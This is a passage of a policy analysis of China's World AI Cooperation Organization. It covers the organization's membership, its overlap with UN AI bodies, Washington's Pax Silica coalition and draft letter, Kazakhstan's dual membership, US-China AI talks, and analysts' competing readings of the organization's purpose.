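India's absence matters more, because WAICO claims to answer the needs of the Global South and India hosted the first summit held there. Hárs offers two explanations: India's hostility toward China grew after Pakistan used Chinese weapons against it, and India prefers to model its rules on European ones. The first can't fully explain India's absence, since India and Pakistan both belong to the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a regional body that China helps lead. India may also see itself as the natural leader of developing countries on AI, and it would gain little from joining a Chinese-led body that claims the same role.

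Thailand did not sign, although its prime minister came to the Shanghai conference and it has close relations with China. Hárs calls this "somewhat of a mystery". Singapore and the Philippines did not sign either. The Philippines has a long dispute with China over the South China Sea.

WAICO's membership still overlaps with the summits'. Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and the WAICO treaty in 2026. The 2027 Geneva summit will be the first since the treaty was signed, and the first chance to see whether WAICO's members stay away or send less senior representatives.

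### The offer to developing countries

Xi called WAICO a response to "the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The priorities that CCTV News reported fit that description. The first is capacity-building through training, joint research and exchanges on policy and technology. The second is matching countries that need AI services with those that can supply them, along with industrial cooperation and shared open-source software. The third is support for the UN.

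China has offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, regional cooperation centers, and open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. The training offer is modest, at 1,000 places a year, or about 27 for each of WAICO's other 37 members if none went to anyone else. Open-weight models may be worth more to a country that can't afford to train its own, but non-members can use them too, so they are a stronger reason to welcome Chinese technology than to join WAICO.

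Hárs suggests that Ethiopia and Kenya, which owe China large sums for infrastructure, joined because they "had little choice but to repay prior favours". He also links Serbia's signature to Chinese investment. He quotes none of the three governments, and debt alone is a weak explanation when so many African countries stayed out.

The terms of membership offer a simpler explanation for why countries join. Joining costs a poor country little, doesn't restrict its other partnerships, and may bring training or equipment. SESEC observes that most members have limited technological capabilities, so even modest help could be useful. The choice of signatories also suggests practical interests. Kazakhstan's signatory is its minister of AI and digital development, Togo's is responsible for digital transformation, and Indonesia's coordinates economic policy.

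WAICO has not begun work, but China can point to earlier activity of its own. In 2024 China sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on cooperation in AI capacity-building, which passed by consensus, and published a plan to carry it out. In October 2026 it released a progress report on the plan at a forum in Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing. *Foreign Ministry Welcomes More Countries to Join the World AI Cooperation Organization* (Li and Xie, 2026) gives Guo's account of the report. He spoke of major actions and practical results over two years, and of every country's right to develop AI independently. He did not say how many people had been trained or how many projects completed, so his account is better evidence of China's intentions than of help delivered.

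### Overlap with the United Nations

A reporter at the Foreign Ministry's briefing on 17 July asked how WAICO relates to the UN's AI bodies. According to Xinhua's *Foreign Ministry: China Will Push for the World AI Cooperation Organization to Start Work Soon* (2026), the spokesperson, Lin Jian, replied that China had always wanted global AI governance to proceed within the UN framework, and that it supported the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation. He did not describe any formal link between WAICO and the UN. CCTV News reported only that WAICO would "explore" cooperation with the UN in future.

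The UN has set up two AI bodies of its own. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments, held its first session in Geneva in July 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and assesses the technology's effects and risks. A Global Fund for AI has also been proposed to help pay for capacity-building. Some of the treaty's functions could conflict with this work.

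| Function | WAICO | United Nations | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks between governments | Council of member states, with an annual session | Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Large in subject, though the Dialogue can't make binding rules |
| Scientific assessment | Joint research, but no scientific organ | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Small |
| Rules and technical standards | Coordinates members' rules and standards | No AI treaty under discussion; the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, writes technical standards | Possible once WAICO starts work |
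| Training and access to AI | First priority | Global AI Capacity Development Network; a group of countries led by China and Zambia | Large |
| Money | Dues, gifts and project income | Proposed Global Fund for AI | Possible if governments create the fund |
| Matching suppliers with users | Platform for members | Not a task of the Dialogue or the panel | Small |

The most immediate overlap is in training, where China is active in both WAICO and the UN. In May 2026 the Chinese and Zambian ambassadors chaired a meeting at UN headquarters of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation in AI Capacity Building. Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026) reports that more than 120 representatives attended and that Gill, the UN technology envoy, spoke. Zambia signed the WAICO treaty two months later. In July, members of the Global AI Capacity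 Development Network met at the Shanghai conference, according to Fudan University's *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time* (2026). The same people and institutions could easily pass work from one organization to the other. But a donor could also put its money into WAICO, where it has more say, and leave the UN's fund empty.

On science, the summits overlap with the UN more than WAICO does, because the nearest counterpart to the UN panel is the scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley Park. LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the General Assembly approved the panel's members by a large majority in February 2026, over strong American objections. China, by contrast, had backed both the panel and the Dialogue in its 2025 Action Plan. That makes it hard to argue that Beijing is simply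 bypassing the UN, although a government can support UN bodies with few powers while building a stronger one of its own.

The main objection to WAICO is that it is outside the UN system, as Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes. The General Assembly has no say over its budget or program, and most UN members have not joined it. The summit series is also outside the UN, and its hosts choose the guests, whereas WAICO is open to every state. Unlike the summits, WAICO is permanent and can take decisions, so its members could gradually start using it to settle matters they would otherwise bring to the UN.

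The UN's AI initiatives cannot produce binding law, and nobody there is discussing a treaty to regulate AI. Magliveras sees this as an opening for WAICO. If it wrote rules, he argues, the UN would find it hard to leave them out of its deliberations. WAICO would then be contributing ideas to the UN, which is roughly what China says it wants, but the ideas would come from an organization that includes neither India nor any Western power. This is only a possibility at present, since WAICO has written no rules.

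Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has kept some distance from WAICO. He attended the signing, which he probably would not have done if he saw WAICO as a threat to the UN. But Hárs points out that he used his visit to Shanghai to argue for stricter regulation of AI and did not explicitly endorse the new organization.

On 23 November 2026 Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. WAICO does not obviously meet that call, because its Council consists of the governments whose conduct an overseer would have to judge, and its treaty creates no independent inspector. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so most of the year he asked for will fall under his successor.

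## How Washington and Western analysts have responded

The framework Guterres asked for would be hard to build without the United States, which rejects global AI governance in principle. It held that position before WAICO existed and applies it to the summits and the UN as well as to Shanghai. In 2026 American officials also drafted a narrower policy that would make partner countries choose between a US-led coalition and China's organization. Meanwhile, President Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to discuss AI risks directly.

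### Washington's general objection

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally. At the New Delhi summit five months later, he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to the White House text, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026). He argued that rules should be local, that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts out developing countries, and that governments could use safety as a pretext for "tyrannical control".

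Kratsios criticized the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance by name, accusing it of maintaining an atmosphere of fear, but did not mention China or the Shanghai conference. Speaking at one of the international summits, he welcomed their move from safety to action to impact, but wasn't sure that the change was "much more than cosmetic".

As an alternative, he offered American technology. Under the American AI Exports Program, US agencies and a new World Bank fund would help developing countries pay for American chips, data centers and models, and Peace Corps volunteers would help put them to use. The program competes directly with the training and open models China offers.

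The administration has been less absolute in practice. It endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, and a White House adviser spoke at the UN Dialogue in July. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said in June that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But he also saw possible benefits in coordinating with other countries on cyberattacks and deepfakes, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*.

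### Pax Silica and the draft letter

Helberg is also the architect of Pax Silica, a coalition to secure supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals. It began in December 2025 with a nonbinding declaration and seven founders: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Ten more members, including the European Union, Germany and Kazakhstan, joined at a second meeting in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, bringing the total to 24 by Tanner and colleagues' count. At the same meeting, the United States and 34 other countries signed a separate AI Opportunity statement, which commits them to little beyond a shared preference for light regulation, joint research and private investment.

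Pax Silica's funding is modest so far. In July, the State Department invited bids for three agreements, worth between $1 million and $50 million each, to build a system that would speed shipments of chips and minerals, starting with Panama's ports. In a Brookings dialogue that month, several participants asked what the coalition had to offer, since it had no public framework or roadmap.

At first Washington did not ask Pax Silica members to keep away from China. In January 2026 Helberg rejected the idea of a "purity test", saying that anyone who applied one would quickly run out of friends (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026, *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI*). By August some officials wanted a stricter line. Reuters reported on 14 August, in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post, that the State Department had drafted a letter to the signatories of the AI Opportunity statement.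 In it, officials wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and that members of Pax Silica could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

The draft does not name China or WAICO, but a US official told Reuters it was meant to show that "you can't have it both ways". The official said it was hard to see how a country could be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while joining an initiative that China had designed to promote a competing vision.

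"Duplicative" is an odd description of WAICO, because WAICO would train officials and match buyers with suppliers, while Pax Silica is meant to secure minerals and chips. The two groups overlap mainly in trying to influence whose technology a country builds on. Neither does what the summits do, and the reported passages of the draft contain no threat to anyone's place at a summit and no objection to visiting the Shanghai conference.

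The department had still not sent the letter by 9 November, according to *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (2026), an opinion piece by Allen Alekeyev in The Astana Times. WAICO gained nine members in its first month, according to The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, but no more by early November. American pressure, including news of the letter, could explain the pause, but the most willing countries may also have joined early.

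### Kazakhstan's case

Kazakhstan is the only country known to belong to both Pax Silica and WAICO. Its minister for AI, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington on 25 June, and Kazakhstan signed the WAICO treaty in Shanghai three weeks later. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* (2026) gives the reasons for joining Pax Silica as investment, technology transfer, and a chance to process minerals and make components instead of exporting raw materials.

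Kazakhstan has something to gain from both China and the United States. During President Tokayev's July visit to Shanghai, Kazakh and Chinese companies signed more than 70 agreements with a stated value above $15 billion, some involving Huawei, robotics and a large data center site. Kazakhstan developed its national language model with China's 01.AI but bought OpenAI licenses for its teachers.

Washington also wants Kazakhstan's uranium. The country mined about 40 percent of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 percent of what American reactor operators received, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). Expelling it from a coalition meant to secure supplies would be awkward.

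After the Reuters report, the Kazakh government did not comment publicly on the draft and kept working with both partners. On 18 August the Kazakh and Chinese academies of sciences agreed to build an AI platform for research. A few weeks later, Tokayev told Xinhua that AI should not become an instrument of "geopolitical confrontation and pressure" and that his approach was aligned with Beijing's. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Prepares for China Investment Forum While Pursuing U.S. AI Ties* (2026) cautions that no link between those remarks and the draft has been established. It also found no public evidence that Kazakhstan had been told to choose, and no announcement that it was reconsidering Pax Silica. Kazakhstan was still in both groups in November.

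Uzbekistan, which has joined WAICO but not Pax Silica, was more open about what it wanted. Bobur Khodjaev, an aide to its president, praised American chips and models but said that Chinese open-source models were much cheaper. "And we would like to have access to both," he said in a speech quoted in Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026).

Kazakhstan shows that dual membership is possible as long as Washington does not carry out its threat. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if Washington did. Much would depend on the draft's condition about conflicting expectations, because WAICO's treaty requires so little of its members that Kazakhstan could argue there is no conflict. That argument would weaken if WAICO adopted binding rules, or if American officials objected to membership itself.

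Wong and his co-authors, two of whom teach at the University of Hong Kong, advise Southeast Asian governments to keep their options open too. They point out that in June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to limit two of its most advanced models to US nationals. The department later lifted the order, but the episode showed how suddenly Washington could cut off even friendly countries. They describe Malaysia and Indonesia as having stayed "out of the fray", which is true only of Pax Silica, since both countries have signed the WAICO treaty.

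### Direct talks with China

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and AI came up each time. After their Beijing meeting in May, both governments announced plans for official AI talks, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one aim was to keep powerful models away from nonstate groups.

Xi's state visit to Washington in September produced two more specific agreements. The governments would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round in November, and open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House and Beijing described the dialogue differently. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the White House called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".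 Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used the ordinary term throughout.

Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he hoped to set up a way for the two countries to notify each other of risks and to compare standards for testing large models, according to Ifeng's *US to Focus on "Superintelligence" in Talks With China* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that he told CNBC after the meeting that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That is broader than the 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported a deal on minimum safety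 guardrails, but that phrase is loose enough to cover a great deal or very little.

Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the Shenzhen meeting left the United States and China still far apart on AI chips and export controls.

These talks suggest that the administration is willing to discuss AI with China, even the testing of advanced models, but wants to do so directly rather than through an organization based in Shanghai. Model testing and incidents are closer to the Bletchley and Seoul agendas than to anything in WAICO's treaty. If the two governments handle these subjects between themselves, both venues could lose some of their purpose. But direct cooperation could also help them. Participants in the Brookings dialogue doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much on AI unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated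 on particular problems.

### Britain and the European Union

Neither Britain nor the EU is known to have published a policy on WAICO, and it is unclear at what level either took part in the July 2026 conference. Their membership in Pax Silica is better evidence of their positions. Britain helped found it, and the EU, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands joined in June 2026, after Finland and Sweden. France, an EU member, was not among the 24 signatories that month.

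European governments can join an American supply-chain coalition without accepting the American view of regulation. Helberg and other US officials have criticized the EU's AI Act. At the UN Dialogue, the European Commission's Roberto Viola called for an independent scientific basis for policy and warned against a race to the bottom. European governments agree with Washington about securing chips and minerals, but their positions on rules and the UN are in some ways closer to what China says it wants.

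Countries that stay out of WAICO can still attend WAIC. France and Germany both accepted the Paris statement's mention of the conference, and attending a conference is a much smaller step than joining a treaty organization.

India, another summit host, has also joined Pax Silica, which gives it a reason besides its rivalry with China to stay out of WAICO. Three of the four summit hosts are members of the American coalition, and the fourth is connected to it through the EU. None of the four belongs to WAICO. Officials could therefore come to treat the summits as part of the American camp, even though the present American government has been one of the summits' sharpest critics.

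### A parallel institution, a container or a show?

Most outside analysts have written about WAICO rather than the annual conference, and they disagree about its purpose. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, sees it as part of a Chinese strategy of building parallel institutions. He argues in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments published by the Slovakia-based institute CEIAS, that WAICO can matter without replacing existing forums. In his view, it can train officials, convene governments and coordinate standards until state control of information seems normal, and its members can then promote that approach in more influential forums.

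The treaty gives WAICO the functions Caster describes, so it allows the route he fears. But WAICO has not begun work, and he accepts that China's bid for leadership is still "more aspirational than impactful". He also urged Europe to watch which countries followed Serbia into the organization. Georgia, which like Serbia is a candidate for EU membership, has since joined.

Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, thinks it may be a mistake to treat WAICO mainly as a rule-making body. It looks to her like an umbrella for AI projects that China already runs with individual countries. She expects it to bring China more partners, support for its positions at the UN and openings for its technology. Norms might then spread along with Chinese models and data centers rather than through documents. Caster and Blablová could both be right, since bilateral aid can also spread standards. Caster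 would watch what officials learn and say in other forums, while Blablová would watch what technology countries install.

Blablová also suggests that WAICO could improve AI safety if it encouraged stricter testing. Studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to trick into harmful behavior than comparable Western ones.

Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) puts more weight on the models themselves, arguing that China's bid to set rules would get little attention without powerful, cheap open-weight models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, which appeared just before the conference. It also points out that Chinese officials have discussed limiting foreign access to the best models, which would weaken WAICO's appeal. In the CEIAS collection, Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argues that free models bring in so little profit that China's developers may struggle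 to keep up the effort.

Chatham House describes all 29 founders as countries of the Global South, as does CEIAS in its introduction. But the list includes Russia, Belarus and Serbia, which do not fit the usual meaning of the term. Their presence suggests that political ties to Beijing, as well as a need for help with AI, influenced who signed.

The participants in the Brookings dialogue were the most dismissive. Tanner and colleagues' summary, which does not name the speakers, reports the view that WAICO was "more of an optics exercise" without clear commitments. Some of the speakers' evidence was wrong. They thought there were few African participants, but about a third of the original signatories were African, though most African countries did not join. They also described the membership as concentrated among large emerging economies, but it includes Laos, Lesotho and Kyrgyzstan. Their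 complaint about commitments is better supported, since the treaty requires little of its members.

### Boycott or engagement?

The Asia Society's Graylin weighs two interpretations of WAICO. In the competitive one, China wants to set standards and make countries dependent on its technology before the UN can agree on anything binding. In the complementary one, WAICO's plans for training, computing power and data closely match the proposed UN fund for AI, so the two could work together. Graylin judges that the competitive interpretation is right about China's intent and the complementary one is right about the substance of WAICO's work.

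He therefore recommends that Western governments engage with WAICO rather than boycott it. If they ignored it, he argues in Graylin and colleagues, they would leave AI for developing countries to Beijing just as the UN had recognized the subject's importance. They could instead become observers, help write standards for evaluating models, and make WAICO's programs compatible with the UN fund. In Shanghai, he heard unprompted support for an international standard for safety evaluation, modeled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

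Graylin takes seriously the skeptics' fear that Western participation would give Chinese standard-setting "multilateral cover" and lend respectability to rules on political content. He answers that a deal can be worth having even if it requires no sacrifice from Beijing, as long as it improves on the present situation and gives outsiders something new to verify. He cites the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed while expecting to remain adversaries. The AI incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September follows similar logic, although it is unrelated to WAICO.

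Observer status would let a Western government see how WAICO works without paying dues or voting for its decisions, but nobody can have it until the treaty takes effect. The draft American letter might also make governments hesitate. Its reported wording concerns membership, which observers don't have, but officials who wanted a complete break with WAICO might not care about the difference. For now, a government can learn much of the same by sending people to the July conference, without making any commitment.

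In almost all of this argument, analysts compare WAICO with the UN, Pax Silica or American technology. Caster compares it with internet governance forums, Graylin compares it with the UN's work, and Chatham House contrasts Chinese and American AI strategies. Tanner and her co-authors discuss the conference alongside that summer's G7 and UN meetings, but they don't compare it in any detail with the summit series that began at Bletchley Park. So analysts who call WAICO a rival are rarely claiming that the Shanghai conference is a rival to the summits.
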